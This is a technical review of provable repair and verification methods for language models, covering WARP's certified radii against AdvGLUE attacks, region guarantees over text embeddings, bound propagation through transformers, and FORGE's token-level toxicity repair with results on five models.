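The radius guarantee starts from the fact that a network can only change its output so fast. The spectral norm of a matrix is the most it can lengthen any vector, and neither tanh nor ReLU increases the distance between two inputs. If **v** moves by some distance, the logits therefore move by at most *L* times that distance, where *L* is the product of the spectral norms of **M** and **W**. Hsu and colleagues certify that the label stays the same as long as **v** moves no further than

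margin / (2*L*)

Their proof assumes that the margin also changes by at most *L* times the distance, which isn't quite right. The margin is the difference between two logits, so if one rises and the other falls by the same amount, the margin changes by √2 times the distance the logits move. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018), whose result Hsu and colleagues build on, includes the √2. The certificate is still valid because the 2 in its denominator keeps the margin from shrinking by more than 71% within the radius, so the margin stays positive.

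On SST-2, the median radius was 0.211 for DistilBERT and 0.016 for BERT. Hsu and colleagues say BERT's is smaller because its repair needed a larger weight change, which raised the spectral norm. But BERT's layer already had a norm of 13.4 before the repair, compared with 1.5 for DistilBERT's, so much of the difference existed before the repair.

To test how conservative the radius is, they moved each repaired vector increasingly far in 1,000 random directions until the label changed. The median distance was 25 times the radius for DistilBERT, and 250 or 400 times for BERT, depending on the task. They conclude that the repaired texts are far more robust than the certificate guarantees, but this doesn't follow for DistilBERT. In 768 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the most damaging one, and even the closest of 1,000 usually has only about 12% of its length along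 that direction. If the margin were linear and *L* were exactly its slope, the label would still first change at about 17 times the radius in this test. DistilBERT's figure of 25 is not much higher, so a deliberate attack on its feature vectors might succeed not far outside the radius. BERT's much higher figures do suggest that the bound is loose.

A more serious limit is that the radius measures distance at the input of the repaired layer, not in words. A one-word change passes through the whole encoder before it reaches **v**, and WARP does not bound how far **v** then moves. Hsu and colleagues measured how far 1,207 real attack sentences were from the nearest repaired vector in DistilBERT. The median distance was 36.9 times the radius, and only five sentences were within 20 times the radius. For BERT, every attack was at least 90 times the radius away. DistilBERT was more accurate on closer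 sentences, classifying 87.8% correctly between 20 and 25 times the radius and 46.8% beyond 50 times, but this is a measured trend far outside the certified region.

### Results on BERT and DistilBERT

The experiments use two tasks: classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2), and deciding whether one statement follows from another (RTE). The attacks come from the AdvGLUE benchmark, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built in *Adversarial GLUE* by altering ordinary test sentences without changing their meaning. Some attacks swap in synonyms, and others introduce typos such as "fo01ish". The benchmark includes an automatic attack only if it fooled three classifiers, including a version of BERT, and human annotators still agreed on the original label.

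| | DistilBERT, SST-2 | BERT, SST-2 | DistilBERT, RTE | BERT, RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair set | 108 | 105 | 47 | 50 |
| Preservation set | 800 | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| General set | 2,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Unseen attacks | 1,207 | 1,207 | 222 | 222 |

The unseen attacks are new sentences, but they come from the same six attack methods as the repair set. For SST-2, the preservation and general sets are Yelp reviews of businesses rather than film reviews, so the results don't show how much accuracy the models lost on ordinary SST-2 sentences. For RTE, both sets come from the task's training data.

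Hsu and colleagues compared WARP with LoRA on the same layer and with fine-tuning the whole model. Each cell below gives percent accuracy on the repair set, the general set and the unseen attacks.

| Model and task | Original | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | WARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 5.6 / 98.2 / 22.3 | 75.9 / 97.5 / 56.7 | 100 / 93.6 / 50.2 | 100 / 91.4 / 69.0 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 1.0 / 98.5 / 23.2 | 91.9 / 98.0 / 60.0 | 100 / 93.8 / 56.7 | 100 / 92.7 / 64.7 |
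| DistilBERT, RTE | 0.0 / 99.2 / 37.4 | 62.7 / 97.0 / 32.3 | 100 / 80.8 / 36.3 | 100 / 83.8 / 44.1 |
| BERT, RTE | 10.0 / 99.0 / 39.3 | 45.5 / 99.0 / 40.6 | 100 / 87.4 / 40.1 | 100 / 86.2 / 47.9 |

Full fine-tuning also repaired every listed text, so WARP's advantage over it is in generalization, which neither method guarantees. WARP did best on unseen attacks in all four experiments, but its general accuracy was 5 to 13 points lower than LoRA's. When Hsu and colleagues gave WARP a preservation set of 2,400 reviews for BERT on SST-2, it scored 60.8% on unseen attacks and 95.5% on the general set. LoRA, with only 800 of those reviews, scored 60.0% and 98.0% but left 8% of the repair set uncorrected.

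The gain on SST-2 is partly due to StressTest, an attack that is easy to defend against. It adds stock phrases such as "and true is true" to a sentence, so a model that learns to ignore them in the repair set should also ignore them elsewhere. DistilBERT's accuracy on these sentences rose from 6.4% to 92.9% with WARP and to 89.1% with LoRA. Its average accuracy on the other five attacks still rose from 25.5% to 64.3% with WARP.

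The RTE results are much weaker. WARP got 44.1% and 47.9% right, below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing on a two-class task. For BERT, the preliminary fine-tuning alone raised accuracy on unseen attacks from 39.3% to 42.8%. The QP added another 5.1 points, but the test had only 222 texts, so that gain could be chance.

### What happens without a preservation set

Hsu and colleagues also varied the size of the preservation set for DistilBERT on SST-2.

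| Preserved reviews | General accuracy | Unseen attacks | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 79.5% | 1.057 |
| 50 | 52.9% | 76.9% | 0.305 |
| 200 | 79.8% | 72.0% | 0.255 |
| 800 | 91.4% | 69.0% | 0.211 |
| 2,400 | 95.8% | 64.3% | 0.138 |

With no preservation set, the repaired network was wrong on almost every ordinary review, yet it had the highest accuracy on attacks and the largest certified radius. It had in effect swapped the two labels. After the preliminary fine-tuning, DistilBERT got 20.9% of the unseen attacks right, so a network that always gave the opposite answer would get 79.1%, almost exactly the repaired network's score. DistilBERT had misclassified every text in the repair set, and reversing all its answers was probably the smallest change that would fix them.

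A score on unseen attacks is hard to interpret without the general accuracy, since the benchmark's automatic attacks were selected for fooling models like these. The guarantees don't reveal the problem either, because the network with swapped labels classified its whole repair set correctly and there were no preserved texts for the preservation guarantee to cover.

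## Extending a guarantee from listed sentences to regions of text

A region guarantee for text is useful only if the region contains sentences that people might type. WARP's certified radius fell short because it surrounds a feature vector deep inside the model, and hardly any of the real attack sentences came near it. Researchers have tried three kinds of region: every version of a sentence that a list of word substitutions allows, balls or boxes around embeddings, and shapes fitted to a set of paraphrases.

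### Counting word substitutions

Suppose a film review has eight words that a writer could replace, with five alternatives for each. Counting the original word, every position has six options, so the review has 6<sup>8</sup> = 1,679,616 versions. If the rule allows at most three replacements, the number is

1 + 8 · 5 + 28 · 25 + 56 · 125 = 7,741

where 28 and 56 are the numbers of ways to pick two and three of the eight positions. A repairer can run a text classifier on all 7,741 versions in a few minutes. That gives a point guarantee for the whole set, with no need for sound bounds.

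An output-layer repair can cover the larger set too. The 1.68 million stored feature vectors take up about 5.2 GB, at 768 components of four bytes each. An LP with an inequality for every version would be slow, but the solver can start with a few hundred inequalities. After each solve, the repairer multiplies the new output layer by all the stored vectors, adds inequalities for the versions that still fail, and solves again.

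The limit on replacements affects the number of versions more than the length of the sentence does. A sentence with 20 replaceable words has about 3.7 quadrillion versions, but only 147,351 of them have three replacements or fewer.

People also reword sentences by adding, dropping and reordering words. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out that earlier work on verifying transformers covers only word substitutions. A transformer receives one vector for each position, so adding a word near the start moves every later word to a new position and changes most of the input. The paper names ARC as the only technique that could verify a model against arbitrary combinations of such changes, and ARC works only on recursive models such as LSTMs. A guarantee for listed sentences avoids this difficulty, since a sentence with an extra word is one more sentence to run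 through the model.

### Balls and boxes around embeddings

A ball contains every vector within some distance of its centre, and in a box each component can vary by up to a fixed amount. Verifiers can analyse both shapes. For text, the centre can be the word vectors that enter the first block or a single vector that represents the whole sentence.

A box that covers the six options at one position of the film review has to contain all six word vectors. Eight such boxes, one for each position, contain all 1.68 million versions of the review. They also contain infinitely many combinations of vectors that don't correspond to any words, and a proof has to cover those too. Boxes can't express the limit of three replacements, because each position varies independently of the others, so a repairer who cares about 7,741 sentences would have to prove the condition for all 1.68 million.

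Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, study the second case, regions around a vector for the whole sentence. Their example is a chatbot that has to say it isn't human when a user asks, as proposed laws would require. A classifier has to recognize the question in all of its countless phrasings, from "Are you a Robot?" to "Am I speaking with a person?"

In image work, every point in a region is itself an image, but Casadio and colleagues observe that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified text region correspond to valid sentences. They call this mismatch the embedding gap. They measure verifiability as the share of regions in which a verifier can prove that the classifier gives every vector the same label. They also measure generalisability, which is how well the regions capture sentences not used to build them, by testing on automatically generated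 variants. When the regions are balls, smaller ones are easier to verify but contain few new sentences.

A region can also contain sentences that don't belong there. In the chatbot example, Casadio and colleagues had the language model Vicuna rephrase the question "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which doesn't ask whether the chatbot is human. If both sentences have embeddings in the same verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify the second one.

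### Regions fitted to paraphrases

Casadio and colleagues build the region from variants of a sentence instead of choosing a radius. They generate the variants by changing characters, words or the whole sentence, then embed them all and enclose the vectors in a shape. The ideal shape would be the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the vectors, but computing its faces is infeasible in high dimensions. They use a box instead and rotate it to fit the vectors more closely.

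A two-dimensional example shows why rotation helps. Suppose three paraphrases have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The smallest upright box around them has an area of 4 and includes the corner (0, 2), where an unrelated question might be. A box turned by 45 degrees can shrink to the line segment through the three points, which excludes that corner.

Casadio and colleagues found in their experiments that regions fitted to paraphrases were more verifiable and more generalisable than balls. They also compared the regions' volumes to check whether size alone explained the improvement, and they attribute part of it to size and part to shape. Training the classifier on the worst vectors that a search found inside the fitted regions improved verifiability further without reducing generalisability.

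These proofs cover the classifier but not the encoder, because the classifier takes a sentence embedding as its input. They hold for every vector in the region, but checking whether a new question falls inside it requires embedding the question first. Running the classifier on that embedding then takes almost no extra compute.

### What repairing the points gives for free

An output-layer repair covers the convex hull without anyone having to compute it. Let *y* be the wanted class and *c* a competitor. Let **d** be **w**<sub>y</sub> − **w**<sub>c</sub>, as before but without the normalization's scales, and let *e* be *y*'s bias minus *c*'s. Then *y* leads *c* by **d** · **h** + *e*. This lead is linear in **h** apart from the constant *e*, so the corner argument for polytopes also applies.

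If one paraphrase has a margin of 1 and another has a margin of 3, a vector a quarter of the way from the first to the second has a margin of 1.5. A repair that gives every listed paraphrase a margin of at least 1 therefore gives every vector in their convex hull at least that margin.

This is a true region guarantee, over infinitely many feature vectors, but we can conclude very little about sentences from it, partly because of the region's geometry. The hull of 100 vectors is at most 99-dimensional, so it has no volume in a 768-dimensional space, and the feature vector of a new paraphrase will almost never lie exactly in it. The margin extends the guarantee some distance beyond the hull. If the lead at a point in the hull is 1, the competitor can't overtake within a distance of 1/‖**d**‖ from that point. Whether that distance reaches the next paraphrase depends on how far apart the encoder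 places paraphrases.

The more basic reason is that nobody knows which sentences the encoder maps into the hull. Suppose a repair covers "Who runs Halden Foods?" and "Who heads Halden Foods?" The vector for "Who leads Halden Foods?" may lie outside the thickened hull, while the vector for "Who audits Halden Foods?" may lie inside. The repairer could check by running the encoder on both sentences, but the output layer would then give the answers directly, without any need for the hull. The hull is useful only with a proof that a whole set of sentences maps into it, which requires a sound bound on the encoder's output.

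### Repairing the worst case over a box

Suppose a verifier has bounded the encoder over some region of text, and has shown that every resulting feature vector lies in a box with centre **m** and radius *r*<sub>i</sub> in component *i*. The lowest possible lead over that box is

**d** · **m** + *e* − Σ *r*<sub>i</sub>|*d*<sub>i</sub>|

because in the worst case every component sits at whichever edge of the box hurts most.

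For example, let the centre be (2, −1), the radius 0.5 in each component, **d** = (1, 1) and *e* = 0. The lead at the centre is 1. The worst vector is (1.5, −1.5), where the lead is 0. Lowering the second weight by 1/3 makes **d** = (1, 2/3), and the worst lead becomes

2 − 2/3 − 0.5 · (1 + 2/3) = 0.5

Raising the first weight by 1/3 works equally well, so an LP that minimizes the sum of absolute changes could return either change. A QP would change both weights by 1/6.

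An LP can't contain absolute values directly, so the repairer adds an unknown *t*<sub>i</sub> for each component, with *t*<sub>i</sub> ≥ *d*<sub>i</sub> and *t*<sub>i</sub> ≥ −*d*<sub>i</sub>, and requires

**d** · **m** + *e* − Σ *r*<sub>i</sub>*t*<sub>i</sub> ≥ required margin

Tao and colleagues' corner method would have to list all 2<sup>768</sup> corners of a box in 768 dimensions. This formulation accounts for the worst corner with a single inequality. The extra unknowns it introduces depend only on the weights, so all regions share them. In a two-class text classifier, 100 regions add 100 inequalities and 768 unknowns in total.

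A language model needs a separate set of extra unknowns for every competing token, or about 410 million unknowns with 100,000 tokens and 4,096 features. The shortcut that PRoViT uses for images would avoid this. The repairer changes only the wanted token's row, calculates the highest logit any other token can reach over the box, and requires the wanted token's lowest logit to exceed it. This is sound but stricter than necessary, because the two extremes may occur at different feature vectors.

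The verifier has to run only once per region, since changing the output layer doesn't affect the encoder's bounds. But the box is larger than the set of feature vectors that real sentences produce. If one region should be positive and another negative, and their boxes overlap, the LP has no solution, even if the real sentences' feature vectors are well apart. Infeasibility therefore no longer proves that the output layer can't be repaired.

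### Bounds that depend on the new weights

Constant bounds stop working when an edit covers several layers. Changing one layer alters the range of values that reaches the next, so a bound calculated before the edit may be wrong after it. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) introduced PREPARED, which treats the bounds as unknowns in the LP.

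Suppose a ReLU unit multiplies an input *x*, which can be anything from 1 to 2, by a weight *w* = 2. Its output can reach 4, and the repair has to keep it at or below 3. PREPARED represents the highest output with a new unknown *u* and adds the constraints

*u* ≥ *w*, *u* ≥ 2*w*, *u* ≥ 0, *u* ≤ 3

The first two cover both ends of the input range, and the third covers the ReLU. The smallest change that satisfies all three lowers *w* to 1.5. A constant bound would have to hold for every weight the solver could return. In the paper's experiments, each weight could change by up to 10, so *w* could reach 12 and the constant bound would be 24.

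To keep everything linear, PREPARED changes only the biases in edited layers after the first, because multiplying an unknown bound by an unknown weight would produce a quadratic term. It also uses a loose lower bound for a ReLU, equal to a fixed fraction of the input's lower bound, with the fraction chosen in advance. If the fraction is 1 and the input can fall to −1, the bound is −1, although a ReLU never outputs less than 0.

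On networks from a 2022 verification competition, PREPARED solved all 423 problems that involved a single property, each within 45 seconds. APRNN solved 117 and DL2, a fine-tuning method, solved 185, each combined with a verifier. The competition supplies no data for measuring accuracy, so Tao and Thakur couldn't tell how much these edits reduced it. They did measure accuracy on two image classifiers, with 17.2 and 51.9 million weights. PREPARED guaranteed the labels of 50 foggy images and of all versions of them with small pixel changes, while ordinary accuracy fell by 3.99 and 0.69 percentage points, respectively.

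#### The sentiment transformer

Tao and Thakur also edited a 12-layer BERT-style sentiment classifier, but they don't say how many weights it has. Each region was a box around one sentence's embedding, with a radius of 0.0001 or 0.0005 in every component. They used a verifier called DeepT to bound the encoder and included only the sentences DeepT could handle, which were 66 at the smaller radius and 26 at the larger.

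| Method | Certified at 0.0001, of 66 | Accuracy | Certified at 0.0005, of 26 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 60 | 84.07% | 24 or 25 | 84.07% |
| PREPARED | 66 | 83.52% | 26 | 82.42% |
| DL2 with a verifier | 52 | 82.97% | 23 | 79.67% |
| APRNN | 61 | 83.47% | 23 | 81.32% |

(The paper gives the number certified before the edit at the larger radius as 24 in its text and 25 in its table.) PREPARED took 981 seconds for the first set and 326 for the second.

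PREPARED was the only method to certify every sentence, but the test was easy. The edit had to add proofs for only six sentences in one set and one or two in the other. Some of those sentences may already have been robust, since DeepT can fail to prove robustness that exists. The final edits also changed only the last layer, so the bounds on its input were constants and the LP had much the same form as the worst-case LP above. The result is therefore little evidence that PREPARED can edit several layers of a transformer at once.

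The LP may even have been stricter than necessary. As Tao and Thakur write the output condition, PREPARED bounds each logit separately and then compares the bounds. If the rows are (2, 1) for the wanted class and (1, 0) for its competitor, their difference is still (1, 1), so the wanted class's worst lead over the earlier box with centre (2, −1) is 0. But within that box the wanted logit can fall to 1.5 and the competitor's can rise to 2.5, so separate bounds give a worst lead of −1.

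The small radii are the larger problem. Another word's vector lies inside one of these boxes only if every component is within 0.0005 of the original's. Different words are almost certainly further apart than that, so each box probably contains just one sentence. If so, the guarantee covers no more text than a point guarantee on the 66 and 26 sentences would.

### Moving the features instead of the output weights

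ProRepair, by Ma and colleagues, repairs a network's early layers by working backward from the correct output. It leaves the later layers unchanged and looks for feature vectors that they already map to that output. The set of all such vectors is the output's preimage. In a deep network the exact preimage is too complicated to compute, so ProRepair uses linear bounds to find a small box to use in its place. It then adjusts the early layers to move the features toward that box.

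In the two-feature example, the later layers consist only of the weight difference (1, 1), so any vector whose components add up to at least 0.5 has the required lead. A suitable target box contains the vectors whose first component is between 1.5 and 2.5 and whose second is between −1 and 0. The original features had a second component between −1.5 and −0.5, so raising it by 0.5 in an earlier layer puts the entire region inside the target without changing the output weights.

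Ma and colleagues report that ProRepair can handle regions with 18 times as many dimensions as earlier methods. Their standard example of a safety property is from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks have only 300 hidden units each. Applying ProRepair's approach to a transformer would require computing bounds repeatedly through attention layers as their weights change, which is much harder than bounding a frozen encoder once.

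ProF, the fairness repair from Ma and colleagues, uses a simpler kind of bound called interval bound propagation, which records only the lowest and highest value of each unit and passes those to the next layer. For a loan decision, ProF might bound the outputs over every application that differs from the original only in the applicant's sex or age. Intervals take little computation, but they widen quickly in deep networks.

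### How far sound bounds reach

Interval bounds can loosen quickly with depth, as a small linear example shows. Suppose each layer turns the pair (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*, *x* − *y*), and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. After one layer, both outputs lie between −2 and 2. After two, the outputs are exactly 2*x* and 2*y*, still between −2 and 2. Interval bounds give −4 to 4 because they are computed as if the two intermediate values were independent, although both come from the same *x* and *y*. After 12 layers, the true range is −64 to 64, but the interval bounds are −4,096 to 4,096.

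DeepT, the verifier from the sentiment test, tracks such connections. It represents a set of vectors as a zonotope, which is a centre plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by its own unknown between −1 and 1. The coordinates share these unknowns, so if one is 1 + ε and another is 1 − ε, their sum is exactly 2, whereas intervals would give a range from 0 to 4. On the 12 linear layers above, a zonotope would give exactly ±64.

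Nonlinear functions still add error. For small input ranges, the gap between the two lines that enclose a GELU grows with the square of the range's width, as the tangent's error does. A larger gap widens the range that enters the next layer.

Softmax is also difficult to bound. Suppose one of two attention scores can be anything from 0 to 1 and the other is fixed at 0. The first position's share of the attention is then between 0.50 and 0.73. A verifier that bounded the numerator and denominator separately would get a range from 0.27 to 1.36, even though a share can't exceed 1.

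In *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) introduced DeepT, a verifier with special rules for softmax and for the products inside attention. They report that it certified radii 28 times larger, on average, than the best earlier method did. DeepT was also the first verifier to certify transformers on long sequences in which any word could change to any of its synonyms. They estimate that checking every version of such a sequence would take 100 to 1,000 times as long. A text repair needs a region like the one formed by these synonym substitutions, because it contains a known set of real sentences. A repairer could combine DeepT's bounds for such a region with the worst-case LP, though PREPARED's published test used the tiny boxes instead.

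*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) improves the bounds for individual functions. Its method, SLiR, fixes the slope of a line and then shifts the line just far enough that the whole curve lies on one side of it. Since every slope gives a valid bound, SLiR can adjust the slopes by gradient descent to tighten the bound on the network's final output. If no formula gives the right shift, SLiR first encloses the curve between two piecewise-linear functions and uses those to find the shift.

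Kern and colleagues tested SLiR on networks with GELU, but these were convolutional image classifiers, not transformers. On a network for handwritten digits with about 2,600 hidden units, SLiR certified 75 of 100 images, and α-CROWN, the method behind a verifier that won the annual competition from 2021 to 2025, certified 70. At most 92 could be certified, because an attack had found counterexamples for the other 8. On a network for colour photographs with about 5,400 hidden units, SLiR certified 21 images and α-CROWN 14, out of a possible 60. The photograph results took almost five hours for 100 images, even though no pixel could change by more than 1/255 of its range.

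Memory is also a limit. Tao and Thakur had to leave the image network VGG16 out of their competition tests because calculating its intermediate bounds exhausted a machine with 384 GB of memory and a 48 GB graphics card. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) enforces hard constraints on the gradients of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, which measure how strongly each part of the input influences the output. These constraints apply at individual inputs, so they don't require bounds over a region of text.

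Bounding a transformer takes especially heavy computation because the verifier must compute a range for every unit at every position in the text. The standard BERT model has 12 feed-forward layers with 3,072 hidden units each. A 20-token sentence therefore requires 737,280 ranges, not counting attention, which is about seven times the 100,000 neurons that Ma and colleagues give as the usual limit for this kind of verification.

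## Repairing generated text one token at a time

A text classifier returns one label for each text, so the repairer knows which output to require, but generated text has no such label. If a language model continues "Our new manager is a woman, and" with "she is an idiot", many other continuations would be acceptable, and the repairer has to choose among them before a solver can compute a repair. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens to choose from at every position. Replacing "idiot" with "engineer" also changes the feature vectors the model computes at every later position, so inequalities written for the old continuation no longer describe the model's behavior.

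FORGE repairs one position, reruns the model, and moves on to the next. Hsu and colleagues used it to make models write less toxic text about people of different genders. A classifier scored the toxicity of each text from 0 to 1.

### Turning a toxic sentence into constraints

For each prompt, FORGE works through these steps:

1. The model writes a continuation by greedy decoding. The classifier scores the text after every token, and the first score above 0.1 marks where toxicity begins.
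2. FORGE deletes each of the last five tokens in turn and scores the text again. It repairs the position whose deletion lowers the score most.
3. It takes the 30 tokens with the largest logits at that position, tries each one there, and lets the model continue. Tokens that lead to a score above 0.1 count as toxic and the rest as acceptable. The acceptable token with the largest logit becomes the safe token, and the few toxic tokens with the largest logits go on a suppression list.
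4. An editor changes the weights to make the model prefer the safe token.
5. The model writes the whole continuation again. If the score has risen by more than 0.02, FORGE restores the old weights, adds the toxic token to a list of tokens to suppress, and tries again. Otherwise it commits the edit.

It then looks for the next toxic position in the text. It stops when no part scores above 0.1, or when it reaches a limit, such as 15 repairs for one prompt.

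Hsu and colleagues tried two editors in the fourth step. One solves a QP on the output layer. The other, a null-space editor adapted from the model-editing method AlphaEdit, changes feed-forward layers in the middle of the network and restricts each change to have little effect on vectors collected from neutral text. Both editors use the same procedure for finding toxic tokens and checking edits, so the experiment is a rare direct comparison of a constraint solver and a model editor on one task.

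### A quadratic program with 3,072 unknowns

GPT-2's output layer has 50,257 rows of 768 weights, about 38.6 million in total. Like WARP, FORGE restricts the change to **Δ** = **PB**, but it takes four columns for **P** from the output matrix, so the unknown matrix **B** has 4 × 768 = 3,072 entries.

The QP minimizes the sum of the squared entries of **B**, subject to two kinds of constraint:

- at the repaired position, the safe token must lead every token on the suppression list by at least 0.1
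- at each protected position, the token that was winning must lead its competitor by at least 0.1

The protected positions come from earlier repairs and from continuations of 50 neutral prompts on subjects such as weather and geography. Unlike the constraints in Hsu and colleagues' WARP, the constraints on these positions are exact as long as the feature vectors stay fixed, because nothing nonlinear follows the output layer.

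The QP had a solution every time. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the output layer's large solution space, which linear algebra makes plausible. At a position with feature vector **h**, the edit changes the logits by **P**(**Bh**). The vector **Bh** has four components, and each token's row of **P** determines how they change its logit. Since **B** has 768 columns, a solver can choose **Bh** separately at up to 768 positions if their feature vectors are linearly independent. Four free numbers are normally enough to put one token ahead of up to four others. Each program has only several hundred constraints, so we should expect it to have a solution, regardless of how much the edit affects other text.

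### What the certificates cover

Hsu and colleagues state three certificates, two about margins and one about the toxicity score.

The first margin certificate guarantees that the safe token scores at least 0.1 higher than each listed toxic token at the repaired position. An unlisted token may still score higher, so the certificate doesn't guarantee that the model will generate the safe token. The example below uses invented numbers, treats each word as one token, and gives **P** a single column so that **Bh** is one number.

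| Token | Logit before | Response to the edit | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiot (listed as toxic) | 5.0 | 0.1 | 5.125 |
| engineer (safe token) | 4.6 | 0.5 | 5.225 |
| embarrassment (not listed) | 4.3 | 0.9 | 5.425 |

The smallest edit that puts "engineer" 0.1 ahead of "idiot" sets **Bh** to 1.25. The certificate holds, but the model now writes "embarrassment".

PRoViT's rule for images would prevent this by changing only the row for "engineer" and raising its logit above the old maximum. But Hsu and colleagues chose the form **PB** partly to stop the solver from changing a rare token's row on its own, and using PRoViT's rule would remove that protection.

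The preservation certificate has the same gap. It guarantees that the token that originally scored highest at each protected position still scores higher than one specified competitor. Hsu and colleagues conclude that this token still scores highest overall, which doesn't follow, because a third token could score higher than both.

An edit can also make a margin certificate irrelevant. Changing the output layer affects every position in the continuation, including those before the repaired one, and FORGE protects only the earlier positions it has already repaired. If "is" changes to "was" earlier in the sentence, the model no longer generates the text for which the solver set the margin.

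Rerunning the model catches such cases if they make the text more toxic, and the third certificate records that check. Each committed edit can raise the toxicity of the full continuation by at most 0.02, so 15 commits for one prompt could raise it by 0.3 without breaking the guarantee. The certificate applies to either editor because it depends only on the rerun. It doesn't cover the final network, because later prompts cause further edits and FORGE reruns only the prompt it is currently repairing. Running the finished network on every repaired prompt would give a point guarantee that covers them all.

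Hsu and colleagues use the same Detoxify score to choose the tokens, decide which edits to keep and measure the final results, so an insult that the classifier misses would pass at every stage. The certificates cover only the prompts used in the repair, which Hsu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

### When the input and output share a matrix

The margin certificates assume that editing the output layer leaves every feature vector unchanged. But some language models also use the output matrix, which has one row per token, to turn input tokens into vectors. Editing this shared matrix changes the vectors that enter the first block, and therefore every feature vector.

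All five models in the experiments share the matrix by default. GPT-2 shares it in Hugging Face's standard configuration. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists shared embeddings for the models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, but not for the 7-billion model. For Llama 3.2, NVIDIA's *Model Information* page lists them for the 1B model, and a table in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists them for the 3B model.

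With a shared matrix, the lead of the safe token is (**w**<sub>y</sub> − **w**<sub>c</sub>) · **h**, where both factors depend on the edit. The constraints are therefore no longer linear, as with queries and keys in attention. The solver would guarantee a margin for the old **h**, but the repaired model would compute a new **h**. The difference between the two could matter, since the QP's edits amounted to between 2.07% and 9.16% of the output matrix's norm.

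Hsu and colleagues treat **h** as fixed and never mention shared embeddings. The margin certificates hold for the repaired models if their code gave the output layer its own copy of the matrix before editing it. Otherwise, the proofs don't apply. The toxicity checks and measured results are valid either way because they come from running the edited models.

Separating the two matrices is easy, but in Llama 3.2 1B the second copy would add about 263 million weights to the model's 1.23 billion. Leaving the shared matrix alone and adding **PBh** to the logits takes less storage. For GPT-2, each committed edit adds 4 × (50,257 + 768) = 204,100 numbers. In Llama models, a repairer could also edit the second matrix of the last feed-forward layer, which the model doesn't reuse for its input. The condition for one token to score higher than another is still linear in that matrix.

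### Results on five models

Hsu and colleagues repaired each model using a few dozen prompts from HolisticBias and tested it on 1,886 others from the same collection. They compared FORGE with two baselines, LoRA on the output layer and fine-tuning of the whole model. Both baselines train the model to make the toxic continuations less likely, and also train it on neutral text to preserve its general ability.

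Bias is the gap between the average toxicity of text about a group of people and the overall average, summed over all groups. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, here segments of Wikipedia articles, so lower is better. Each cell gives the reduction in bias, the reduction in toxicity and the increase in perplexity, all in percent.

| Model | QP | Null-space editor | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
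|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 72.3 / 70.9 / 7.4 | 94.1 / 91.4 / 3.1 | 76.8 / 67.8 / 26.5 | 92.3 / 79.9 / 407 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79.0 / 75.5 / 6.9 | 77.5 / 71.6 / 0.4 | 58.1 / 46.7 / 108 | 84.4 / 69.7 / 8,188 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 87.9 / 90.1 / 6.3 | 77.8 / 70.5 / 0.1 | 56.8 / 58.5 / 20.6 | 87.8 / 63.7 / 3,110 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80.0 / 87.3 / 20.4 | 99.5 / 88.0 / 20.0 | −7.3 / 32.4 / 69.4 | 94.3 / 96.9 / 7,438 |
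| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.4 / 75.9 / 11.9 | 98.7 / 93.7 / 10.5 | 20.7 / 18.8 / 188 | 96.9 / 91.9 / 29,620 |

Both FORGE editors greatly reduced toxicity on prompts outside the repair set, which no certificate covers. The bias figures are less informative, because bias falls whenever toxicity falls by the same proportion for every group. If text about two groups has average toxicity of 0.3 and 0.1, the bias is 0.2. Cutting both averages by 70% also cuts the bias by 70%, although text about the first group is still three times as toxic. The QP's reductions in bias and toxicity are within eight points of each other on every model, so its reduction in bias may come mostly from this effect. The null-space editor did more to even out toxicity between groups, especially on Llama-3.2-1B.

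The perplexity test uses encyclopedia text, and the neutral prompts in the preservation set avoid the subject of the repair, so neither would reveal a model that had become evasive or repetitive whenever a prompt mentioned gender. Such a model could still have zero bias if it gave all of those prompts the same harmless continuation.

Full fine-tuning made the models nearly useless, multiplying the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B by almost 300. The rule for when to stop training was partly responsible. Hsu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment, stopping once perplexity on separate text had risen by more than 20%. Fine-tuning then reduced bias by 82.6%, more than the QP did, but raised perplexity by 22.9%, three times as much as the QP. It is therefore a stronger competitor than it appears in the main table. They report this check only for GPT-2.

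#### The solver against the editor

The null-space editor reduced bias more than the QP on GPT-2 and both Llama models, but less on both Qwen models. To explain this, Hsu and colleagues disabled one feed-forward layer at a time and measured how far toxicity fell. In Llama-3.2-1B, the most influential layer was 67% of the way through the network, at the upper edge of the range the null-space editor changes. In Qwen2.5-3B, it was more than 90% of the way through, close to the output layer.

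The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The paper reports the probe for only two models, and on Qwen2.5-1.5B the QP led on bias by only 1.5 points. On Llama-3.2-1B, where the null-space editor had its best result for bias, the two editors' reductions in toxicity differed by less than one point.

The perplexity results are more consistent, with the QP raising perplexity more on all five models even though its weight change relative to the layers it edited was smaller on each. This fits Fu and Li's objection to judging edits by their size, since an edit along the largest singular directions of the output matrix can shift the logits of many tokens at once.

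The QP, which comes with margin certificates, had more side effects on every model and reduced bias less on three of the five. The two editors also change different layers, so this doesn't show that solving constraints is worse than projecting an edit. A fairer test would apply both to the same layer. But the certificates alone are no reason for a user who cares about new prompts to prefer the QP.

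#### How many prompts needed repair

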